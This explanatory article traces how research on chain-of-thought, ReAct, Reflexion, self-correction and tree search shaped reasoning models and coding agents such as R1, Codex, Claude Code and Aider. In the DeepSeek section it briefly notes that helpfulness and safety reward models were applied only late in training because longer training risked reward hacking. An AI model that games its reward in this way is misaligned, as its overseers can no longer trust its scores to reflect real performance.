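DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. Most were correct R1-Zero answers that people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a more conversational style. Accuracy fell sharply, to 59.0% on AIME, but a round of reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's brought it back up to 74.0%. This round included a small reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

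For the third stage, DeepSeek generated several answers to each of a large set of questions, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them along with 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. This is essentially STaR's filter on a much larger scale. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety only for the final 400 steps, because longer training on those scores risked reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that these less reliable rewards became usable only because the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

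DeepSeek made some of R1's training data with the kind of prompting described in the 2022 papers. To produce examples for trivial sums, it showed its V3 model a worked solution to 5 + 4, including a short chain of thought, and had the model answer other sums in the same way. This is chain-of-thought prompting as Wei and colleagues described it. For some tasks that didn't involve math or logic, DeepSeek also prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before its answer and trained on the result.

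R1 couldn't use tools. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 scored only modestly higher than V3 on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified (49.2% against 42.0%). Turning a reasoning model like R1 into a good agent took further training.

### Does asking for steps still help?

Asking a model to think step by step has become less useful, as we would expect if training has built the behaviour in. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested the request on reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

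With the prompt, models without reasoning training improved modestly on average, but their answers also became more variable, so the prompt could make a model miss a question it would otherwise have got right. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* adds that the gain was largest for models that don't work step by step by default. By 2025, many ordinary chatbots already did, so even the answers without the prompt often included some reasoning. In 2022, by contrast, the same kind of prompt roughly quadrupled a model's score on GSM8K.

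These tests date from June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. But newer models have had more reasoning training, so the prompt has probably not regained its value.

Worked examples, which started this line of work, have done even worse than the bare request. Guo and colleagues found that putting examples in the prompt consistently lowered the performance of R1, one of the models that came out of this work, and they advise users to just describe the problem.

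Majority voting has remained more useful. It raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, so a trained reasoner still makes errors that more samples can correct. But voting doesn't replace reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no comparable training, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% with a vote over 64 attempts. In a long chain of thought, a model can return to an earlier step and fix it, but it can't use one independent attempt to improve another.

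### How strong is the case?

The link between chain-of-thought prompting and R1 gets the top grade, explicit credit, because the R1 report's introduction attributes the technique to Wei and colleagues and to Kojima and colleagues. A citation alone would be fairly weak evidence, since researchers routinely cite related work. The template and the prompted training examples are more convincing because they show the technique in use at identifiable points in the training recipe. They can't show that the idea came only from the Wei and Kojima papers, since Nye and colleagues had published a closely related method and some GPT-3 users had discovered the technique independently.

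STaR's influence on R1 is harder to establish. The third stage of R1's training uses the same steps as STaR (sampling, filtering by the final answer and fine-tuning), but DeepSeek calls this rejection sampling, a general technique much older than STaR. Both methods could easily have come from earlier reinforcement learning. The right grade is "same mechanism only" unless someone at DeepSeek says that STaR influenced R1.

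The chain-of-thought prompting papers probably influenced o1, since OpenAI uses the name "chain of thought" for the same behaviour. The shared name is weaker evidence than an unusual one would be, because everyone in the field used the term by 2024. Still, it is very unlikely that a leading AI company built a model around chains of thought without knowing the best-known work on them. OpenAI has said too little about how o1 works to establish whether STaR or step rewards contributed, and on those statements alone, o1 resembles STaR only loosely.

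## How did ReAct's loop become the standard agent loop?

A model that reasons step by step can still get its facts wrong, and more steps won't help if it can't look anything up. Yao and colleagues designed ReAct, short for "reason and act", so that the model could stop to act, read the result and then continue reasoning. Most coding agents now use this kind of loop. The loop is older than ReAct, which mainly added the written thoughts between actions.

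### Thoughts, actions and observations

A ReAct transcript has three kinds of entry. A thought is free text that the model writes for its own use, an action is a command that software carries out, and an observation is what the software sends back. One of the test environments was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, reprint parts of a worked example from the ALFWorld prompt, which goes roughly like this:

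| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Put a spray bottle on the toilet. |
| Thought | I have to find a spray bottle first. Cabinets are a likely place, so I'll check them one by one. |
| Action | Go to cabinet 1 |
| Observation | There is a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. |
| Action | Open cabinet 2 |
| Observation | There is a candle and a spray bottle. |
| Thought | That's the spray bottle. Now I need to take it. |
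| Action | Take the spray bottle from cabinet 2 |

An ordinary agent picks each action from a fixed set $\mathcal{A}$, based on its context $c_t$, which contains everything it has done and seen so far. ReAct enlarges the set to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is all possible text. If the model picks a thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$, nothing happens in the game, and the new context is just $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. A thought can therefore make a difference only by changing what the model writes next.

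The model learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt, which people wrote by solving tasks and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. For question answering, the examples had a thought before every action. ALFWorld games can take more than 50 steps, so there the model generated thoughts only at some steps, with no fixed schedule.

### Agents before ReAct

WebGPT, which OpenAI published in 2021, already searched and browsed the web to answer questions. It learned this from human demonstrations and feedback, and didn't write out its reasoning between actions. In SayCan, a robotics project from early 2022, a language model proposed actions for a robot, and a second model ranked them by what the robot could do in its surroundings.

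Inner Monologue, also from 2022, fed the results of a robot's actions back to the language model. Yao and colleagues call it the first such closed loop they know of and say ReAct builds on it. Its "monologue" was limited to the state of the scene and what the robot still had to do. Yao's team tested whether freer thoughts helped by restricting ReAct's thoughts in the same way. The restricted version's best success rate on ALFWorld was 53%, compared with 71% for full ReAct.

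### What the thoughts improved

ReAct's main experiments used PaLM 540B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page or submit an answer. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, the model had to buy a product that met every requirement in an instruction.

| Method | HotpotQA | ALFWorld (best run) | WebShop |
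|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only (chain-of-thought) | 29.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 45% | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 71% | 40.0% |
| Systems trained for the task | 67.5% | 37% | 29.1% |
| Human experts | not tested | not tested | 59.6% |

ReAct did worse than plain chain-of-thought on HotpotQA, and Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts to find out why. Invented facts caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures they examined and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, often because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best score, 35.1%, came from a combined system that used ReAct first and fell back on a majority vote over chains of thought if ReAct had no answer after seven steps.

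ReAct's results on ALFWorld and WebShop were much better, and they made the method look attractive to anyone building agents. With two worked examples per prompt, ReAct completed 71% of ALFWorld tasks and beat BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert games for each type of task. The 71% came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. BUTLER was also a fairly weak baseline. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that another team did much better than BUTLER by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model, but they left that result out because the team had trained one model on all the task types together.

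### From parsed text to structured tool calls

The first popular agent software worked by searching the model's text for commands. In early 2023, LangChain, an open-source library for building on language models, offered an agent that explicitly credited ReAct in its name, `zero-shot-react-description`. Its prompt told the model to label its output "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input". The program looked for those labels, ran the chosen tool and added the result to the text as an "Observation". Auto-GPT, an open-source program that became very popular in the spring of 2023, had GPT-4 repeatedly return its thoughts and next command in one block of data until it had met the user's goals. This is the same mechanism as ReAct, though the format alone doesn't show where Auto-GPT's developer got it.

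Ark, the teaching agent from Valente, still uses the labelled format. Its prompt instructs the model to write a thought, an action and an action input, but not an observation, because a model that continues the pattern too far will make up the tool's result. Valente credits the ReAct paper. But ReAct writes an action and its input together, as in `search[entity]`, and the separate "Action Input" label is LangChain's, so Ark's format probably came through LangChain or something modelled on it. Valente had Codex write nearly all of Ark's code, so the label may have come from Codex's training data.

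Parsing text is fragile because one misplaced label can break the loop. Valente started with two open-weight Qwen models and dropped them partly because they didn't follow the format reliably. OpenAI had meanwhile addressed the problem through training. In March 2023 it launched ChatGPT plugins, which let the chatbot call outside services, and in June it offered developers function calling. The developer describes each available function and its inputs, and the model is trained to reply with a structured request that names a function and fills in the inputs. OpenAI didn't need ReAct for the idea of training a model to use tools, as it had trained WebGPT to use a browser in 2021.

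In Codex, three types of log item correspond to ReAct's thought, action and observation after this change. In the log that Bolin prints for the README request, the model's first reply contains a "reasoning" item and a "function_call" item that holds the command. The command's output becomes a third item, "function_call_output", with the same ID as the call.

Bolin never mentions ReAct, although the text descriptions of the post's diagrams contain the words thoughts, actions and observations. So many developers used those words by 2026 that they are weak evidence of where OpenAI got the design.

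The ReAct paper argued that people could read an agent's thoughts and even correct the agent by editing them. That advantage has partly disappeared. In Codex, the reasoning item contains a short readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decode. Codex sends the block back with each request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning, but users can't read or edit the block.

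### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025 Anthropic recommended giving Claude a tool called "think" for long tasks with many tool calls. Willison (2025) points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing. Claude calls it with a piece of text, and the scaffold adds the text to the log. This is almost exactly ReAct's definition of a thought. The format is also similar. Thoughts in ReAct's ALFWorld prompt were commands that began with "think", and the game returned "OK".

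Anthropic's post doesn't mention ReAct, but its sample definition comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author, was on the τ-bench team, so this case counts as "same mechanism plus a documented link" rather than "same mechanism only".

On τ-bench's retail tasks, the tool raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On the harder airline tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 57% when Anthropic combined the tool with a prompt containing examples of how to reason about the airline's rules. The tool helped much less without that prompt. Anthropic added a similar tool to its setup for SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software bugs, and measured an average gain of 1.6%.

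The tool soon became mostly unnecessary. Claude's built-in reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, originally happened only before the model began its response, so the tool let Claude reason about results that arrived later. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the tool in most cases. *Think Tool*, the manual page for a similar tool in Docker's agent software, also calls its tool unnecessary for models that can reason internally. Developers thus first used prompts to get models to reason between actions, then added a tool to the scaffold, and later trained models to do it.

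### How common is the loop?

The basic loop is short enough to write out in full:

```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat up to MAX_STEPS times:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply
    for each call in reply:
        result = run(call)
        add result to history
return "step limit reached"
```

If the model writes some reasoning before a tool call, this program stores it with the rest of the reply. It has no code specifically for thoughts, so an acting-only agent could use exactly the same program.

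Two source-code studies show how common ReAct's loop is, but not how many teams took it from the paper, because both classify agents by the structure of the loop. Barbaste and colleagues write that all eleven systems they studied implement variations of ReAct. Rombaut found that 7 of 13 agents use a ReAct loop as their main control structure (SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, mini-swe-agent, Cline and OpenCode). The other six follow a fixed pipeline, wait for the user between steps, work in separate phases or search a tree of possible actions, though several run a smaller ReAct-like loop inside a phase.

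The two counts also share six agents, and they differ on one of them, Aider. Barbaste and colleagues include Aider among the eleven but note that it has no tool-call loop. Aider's user chooses which files the model sees, and the model replies with edits. Rombaut classifies Aider's loop as user-driven, which seems more accurate, so "ten of eleven" would be a fairer count.

Products add code around these few lines, some of it to address the repetition that Yao and colleagues saw in 2022. Gemini CLI stops if the model makes the same tool call five times in a row, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical calls in a row. Pi's developers deliberately left out any step limit or check for repetition. To save time, Claude Code runs file reads and searches in parallel, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time.

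A few developers do credit ReAct. Google Cloud's *Gemini CLI* documentation says that the agent uses a "reason and act (ReAct) loop". Google researchers had co-written the ReAct paper. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the loop of OpenDev, an open-source agent, as an extended version of ReAct. OpenDev can run a separate thinking phase before each action, and the user can choose different models for thinking and acting.

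### Code as actions, and tools designed for models

Two academic ideas from 2024 changed the "action" part of the loop. The first, CodeAct, appeared in February. The model writes a short program instead of choosing one tool at a time, and the scaffold runs it. An agent checking 200 files for a missing licence notice would need 200 calls to a fixed "read file" tool, and the contents of every file would end up in its context window. With code, it can write one loop that prints only the names of the files without a notice.

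Fixed tools also limit an agent to what its developers thought of. Hellin, Jang and colleagues built a ReAct agent that answered questions about digital models of buildings using 29 hand-written tools. It got 80% of 99 questions right, and 45% of its failures came from faulty or missing tools. In *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), they replaced it with an agent that writes its own Python code, in the style of CodeAct. On a new benchmark, this agent clearly beat a system that writes code once without exploring the data first. They didn't compare the old and new agents on that benchmark, so the gain from code over fixed tools remains unmeasured.

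Among coding agents, OpenHands has the clearest connection to CodeAct. Xingyao Wang led both projects, and the main agent in OpenHands was long called CodeActAgent. Codex can also run tool calls as code, in the JavaScript engine V8. OpenAI could easily have thought of that independently, because Codex is built to write code, so this feature is labeled only "same mechanism".

The second idea came from SWE-agent, which researchers at Princeton released in the spring of 2024. They argued that an agent's commands deserve as much design work as a human user's screen, and they called the result an agent-computer interface. For example, an ordinary terminal may print a whole file of several thousand lines. SWE-agent's own commands for viewing and editing files showed the model a limited window of lines and rejected edits that broke the file's syntax.

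In December 2024, Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* gave developers similar advice and used the same unusual term, "agent-computer interface". This overlap is good evidence of influence. Barbaste and colleagues report that Anthropic later recommended a small number of well-chosen tools and found that rewording tool descriptions improved its SWE-bench scores. In Claude Code's prompt, Anthropic instructs the model to use its dedicated tools instead of the shell wherever possible. Anthropic's stated reason is that this makes the work easier for users to follow and review, so the interface now serves users as well as the model.

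SWE-agent's developers later took the opposite approach with mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is the ordinary bash shell. Its reported scores are in the same range as those of far larger agents. It also remains unusually close to the original ReAct format, since its prompt requires one thought followed by one command on every turn.

### Did the thoughts cause the gains?

The best-known criticism of ReAct comes from Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati at Arizona State University. The first version, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), already concluded that ReAct worked because the worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, not because of the interleaved thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues tested this by changing the examples in three ways.

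They first moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. Then they changed the content of the thoughts, in one version replacing each with a placebo instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Finally, they made the examples less like the task by swapping the names of objects and places for synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or by using examples from a different type of task in the same household. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld.

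| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts removed | 34.3% | 44% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50% |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

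The last row is the most convincing because every model failed almost completely when neither example matched the type of task, even though the household and the available actions stayed the same. A model that had learned a general way of planning from the examples should have done better. GPT-4's second row also weakens the case for ReAct, because the model succeeded far more often without any thoughts.

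The evidence on whether the content of the thoughts matters is more mixed than Bhambri and colleagues suggest. They argue that it hardly matters, but placebo thoughts cut Claude Opus's success rate from 56.6% to 30%. With 60 games per condition, that is a drop from 34 wins to 18, which is unlikely to be chance. Their WebShop results don't settle much either. No model got above 8% with any prompt, whereas PaLM had managed 30.1% even without thoughts, so something else about the setup had probably changed.

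Yao and colleagues' original comparison is the best reply. Their acting-only prompts used the same examples as their ReAct prompts, with the thoughts deleted. The examples therefore resembled the task equally in both conditions, so resemblance could explain why either prompt worked at all, but not why PaLM did better with thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues' own figures fit this reading, since thoughts helped two of their four models and hurt the other two. The benefit seems to have depended on the model, while ReAct's reputation implies a much more general one.

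Doing all the thinking in advance is also easy in ALFWorld. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that they could move the thoughts to the start only because its simulated household doesn't change on its own. A coding agent, however, can't work out why a test failed before running it.

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and agents rely much less on examples that match the task. Ark's prompt, for instance, describes the format and the tools but contains no solved task. Companies now train models both to reason and to call tools, so we can infer little about current products from the weakness that Bhambri and colleagues found in ReAct prompts. Anthropic's retail test is closer to how agents work today, and it found that giving the model a place to think between tool calls helped a little without any examples.

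There is also some evidence that agents have become better at acting on their thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues found that after GPT-3.5 Instruct wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 40% of the time. Rombaut cites a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel of three software agents, in which thoughts and actions did not match in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. The two measures differ, because an action can be valid and still not follow from the thought before it. But in the later study, mismatches were strongly associated with failure, which would be surprising if the thoughts had no effect on the agents' work.

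## What became of Reflexion and self-correction?

If a ReAct agent fails a task and starts over, it knows nothing about its first attempt. Reflexion gives it notes. Shinn and colleagues put an existing agent inside a larger loop:

1. The agent attempts the task, for example by playing an ALFWorld household game with ReAct.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator can be a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
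3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier notes. It then writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The scaffold stores this note in a memory that usually holds only one to three notes, so that the prompt doesn't get too long.
5. The agent starts the task again with the notes in its prompt.

In one game the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next attempt it went straight there and succeeded. It also blamed the failure on looking for the mug before the lamp. That was wrong, since it picked up the mug first in the successful attempt too, but knowing the lamp's location was enough for it to complete the task.

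### Where the feedback came from

Reflexion (Shinn et al.) used a different kind of feedback on each benchmark. In HumanEval, the benchmark closest to a coding agent's work, a model writes short functions from descriptions.

| Benchmark | Feedback between attempts | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 games) | A hand-written rule that flags repeated actions or more than 30 actions | 22 points lower | 97% |
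| HotpotQA (100 questions, GPT-4 with ReAct) | A comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval (Python, GPT-4) | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80.1% | 91.0% |

The ALFWorld figure counts every game the agent won within 12 rounds of attempts, so it isn't comparable with ReAct's 71%, which comes from single attempts. The fair comparison is with an agent that restarted under the same rule but got no notes. That agent stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

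On HotpotQA the evaluator had the correct answer, which a real product wouldn't. The HumanEval result is more relevant to products because the model wrote its own tests without seeing the benchmark's hidden ones. But on MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%.

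Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion with parts removed on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with full Reflexion. With the notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because the agent kept trying to fix code that was already correct. With tests but no notes, it solved 60%. The gain and the drop are only four problems each, so they are suggestive at best.

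### Why models struggle to check their own work

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) came out in the same month as Reflexion and needs no outside evaluator. One model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds. When the draft was a function that added the numbers from 1 to $n$ one by one, the model criticised it as slower than the formula $n(n+1)/2$ and rewrote the code. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but the gain on math was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on the math answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

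*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that this was a general weakness and that earlier successes had relied on outside help. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed the answer and tried again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped once the model's answer matched the correct one, as it had in Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA experiments. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

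| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the correct answer as a stop signal | Without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

Some simple arithmetic explains the pattern. If a model is right with probability $p$ at first, its accuracy after a review is

$$p' = p + (1-p)f - pb,$$

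where $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it fixes and $b$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. Stopping at the correct answer forces $b$ to zero, so the score can't fall. Even guessing then looks like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so two guesses among the untried options would rescue half of the wrong answers and lift GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%. Without the stop signal, GPT-4 on GSM8K would have to fix wrong answers about 21 times as often as it spoiled right ones just to break even.

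Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in the experiment behind one of Self-Refine's largest gains. ChatGPT had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-correction raised its coverage of them from 44% to 67%. But the original prompt never clearly told the model to use all of them. When they added that instruction, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. They also recommend comparing self-correction methods with baselines that use the same number of model calls, and Reflexion needs to pass that test too.

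Their objection doesn't apply to code that comes with good tests, as they point out. A test, a compiler or a linter (a program that scans code for likely mistakes without running it) gives the model information it didn't have, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. In the formula, a passing test keeps $b$ low because it gives the agent a reason to leave the code alone, and an error message raises $f$ by showing where to look. But the check has to cover the mistake. A linter won't detect that a function uses the wrong tax rate, for example.

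The finding came from tests of 2023 models, and *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* disputed it in 2024. Newer models, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, have learned through training to recheck their work, and in 2024 Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to self-correct. The exact losses from 2023 therefore probably don't hold for current models, though outside checks still catch errors that a model misses.

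### The checks that shipped

Aider's main loop most resembles Reflexion. *Linting code for LLMs with tree-sitter* (2024) announced that Aider would lint files after every edit. If the linter finds an error, Aider can send the model a report that shows each faulty line inside its surrounding function, and the model edits the file again. Barbaste and colleagues found that the loop also feeds back test failures and repeats up to three times by default. According to Aider's *Linting and testing*, linting is on by default, but users have to turn on automatic tests.

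Aider's code calls the feedback a `reflected_message`, and Barbaste and colleagues treat the loop as a practical version of Reflexion, Self-Refine and two related methods. But the loop lacks the parts that made Reflexion distinctive. It doesn't ask the model to explain its failure in writing, and the model repairs the existing code instead of starting over with notes. The announcement doesn't mention Reflexion, and programmers were compiling code, reading the error and trying again long before language models. The link to Reflexion is therefore only a loose resemblance. Self-Debugging, a 2023 method that puts the results of running code into the next prompt, is a closer match and would be rated "same mechanism only".

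Other agents have narrower checks. If Gemini CLI can't find the text the model wants to replace, even after several looser comparisons, it uses a second model call to rewrite the edit. This fixes badly formed edits but not faulty program logic. OpenCode includes in the result of every edit the warnings that a code editor would normally display.

If the model has changed code files and tries to end its turn without fresh evidence that the code works, Hermes makes it continue. OpenHands can optionally use a second model to judge each finished run and either accept it or send the agent back. The OpenHands check is closer to what Huang and colleagues warned about, unless the second model can also see real test results.

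Rombaut calls Reflexion's pattern "foundational" to the generate-test-repair loops in coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues write that, apart from Aider, research on self-correction has "stayed largely in the academic literature". Barbaste and colleagues' description fits Reflexion better. These loops are common, but at least one research system, CodeRL, was already using feedback from running programs in 2022, before Reflexion.

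An ordinary agent loop also does most of this without special code. The model runs the tests through a tool call, reads the failure and edits again, and a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to work out what went wrong. That probably left little for a separate reflection step to do. Researchers still build the full method. For instance, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a ReAct agent with Reflexion's evaluator and a memory of at most three notes.

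### Notes that last between sessions

Several products now keep notes from one session to the next, which at first looks like Reflexion's memory. Barbaste and colleagues describe these designs:

| Agent | How it writes memories | What a later session gets |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | A background process extracts memories from recent session logs, and a subagent without network access merges them into files | Memories ranked partly by how often they have been used |
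| Gemini CLI | The model edits memory files, and a subagent proposes additions from finished sessions for the user to approve | Project notes and approved additions |
| Hermes | The model writes to two files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters | A copy of both files that stays fixed for the session |
| Claude Code (March 2026) | The agent saves facts in a folder for each project | Facts about that project |

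Like Reflexion, these systems learn by storing text, without changing the model's weights. Codex works most similarly, because a model reads the record of past work and extracts something worth keeping. But Reflexion writes a note only after a failed attempt and uses it to retry the same task. The products can save a memory without a failure, and they usually use it on a different task. A typical memory might record which test command a project uses.

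This difference also makes bad notes harder to catch. Reflexion tries out each note immediately, and the evaluator checks whether the new attempt worked. A wrong entry in a project's memory could mislead an agent for weeks before anyone noticed. Google's approval step addresses this by having a person check proposed additions.

Shinn and colleagues suggested extending Reflexion's memory with SQL databases or databases that search by similarity of meaning. Codex and Hermes both use SQLite, a SQL database, but this is almost no evidence of influence, since developers use SQLite for many purposes. None of the eleven agents relies mainly on similarity search for its memory. The code shows only a loose resemblance between these features and Reflexion.

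### Does it help to ask for tests?

Rombaut cites a 2026 finding that prompts to add or remove testing changed results by at most 2.6 percentage points. But the original study, *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), covers only whether agents write new test files. Agents in every condition could still run a project's existing tests or make quick checks from the command line.

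Chen and colleagues ran mini-swe-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They told two models that didn't always write test files to write at least one per task, and told two models that usually wrote test files to write none.

| Model | Added instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
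| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tests were useless. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer tasks, and for Kimi the 95% confidence interval was a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2 points. The models also didn't always comply. Gemini started writing test files on only 37% of tasks, partly because it already wrote them on 62%. Chen and colleagues also compared their new runs with public ones, some of which used a slightly different version of the agent.

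The contents of the files help explain the small effect. All five models that wrote enough files to analyse used more statements that printed a value than statements that checked one. The agents often used a "test" to see what the code did, which they could do without creating a file. Reflexion instead used pass or fail results to determine whether the agent would try again.

Rombaut suggests that tests the scaffold runs may matter more than those a model writes on its own initiative. This is plausible, since a scaffold can require a check that the model would have skipped. But Chen and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their results can't confirm it. A direct test would keep the model and prompt fixed and switch a check such as Hermes's on and off.

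## Why did tree search and classical planners stay out of most shipped agents?

When a Reflexion agent fails, it starts the whole task again. With tree search, it could return to an earlier step and try a different branch. Researchers also tried handing the planning to a classical planner, a program that takes a formal description of a problem and searches for a sequence of actions that solves it. Both approaches did well in papers, but few products use them. Rombaut found tree search in the main loop of only two of 13 coding agents, and none of the 13 loops relies on a classical planner.

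### Tree of Thoughts and the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Tree of Thoughts breaks the solution into three equations, each of which replaces two numbers with one. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a program that works like this:

1. The program gives the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next equations. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
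2. In separate calls, the model judges whether each new set of numbers can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times about each set.
3. The program keeps the five most promising sets, drops the rest and returns to step 1. After three rounds it outputs the best result.

This version keeps several branches at once, so it can recover from a bad first choice without backtracking. For small crosswords, the program instead follows one branch until the model judges that some clue has become impossible to fill, then backs up a step and tries another word.

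The table shows results on 100 relatively hard games.

| Method (GPT-4) | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
| Chain-of-thought, majority vote over 100 attempts | 9.0% |
| Up to ten rounds of revision, with feedback on whether the equation is right | 27% |
| Direct answer, best of 100 attempts | 33% |
| Chain-of-thought, best of 100 attempts | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set per round | 45% |
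| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five sets per round | 74% |

The rise from 49% to 74% is a fairer measure of what the search added than the usually quoted rise from 4% to 74%. This is because the 100 chain-of-thought attempts behind the 49% used slightly more generated text than Tree of Thoughts did, and a simple program can check which attempts are correct.

The Game of 24 also suits tree search unusually well. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after the first equation, so having alternatives at that point helps a lot. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, a simpler version of Tree of Thoughts scored 90%, compared with 86% for chain-of-thought. An agent that can run code doesn't need either method for the game. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the number of distinct expressions for four numbers at nearly 13,000, which an ordinary program can check almost instantly.

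### Searching over actions

Two other 2023 methods used Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from Go programs. The search repeatedly follows a path down the tree, extends it, estimates how it will turn out and updates the score of every step on the path. To choose which step $a$ to follow from a state $s$, it picks the one with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q$ is the step's average result so far, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts the times the search took that step, and $w$ sets how much the search favours steps it has rarely tried. Suppose one step has averaged 0.6 over ten visits and another 0.5 over two. With $w = 1$, the first gets about 1.10 and the second about 1.61, so the search tries the second again.

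In RAP (Reasoning via Planning), the language model both proposes actions and predicts what each would do. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) tested it on Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks into a given arrangement. With 20 rounds of search, the open model LLaMA-33B solved 64% of 201 problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved about 3%, and the much stronger GPT-4 solved about 48%. But RAP had extra help, since its program listed the legal moves and counted how many of the goal's conditions each arrangement met. On GSM8K, where no such count was available, RAP scored 51.6%, not far above the 46.8% for a majority vote over ten chains of thought.

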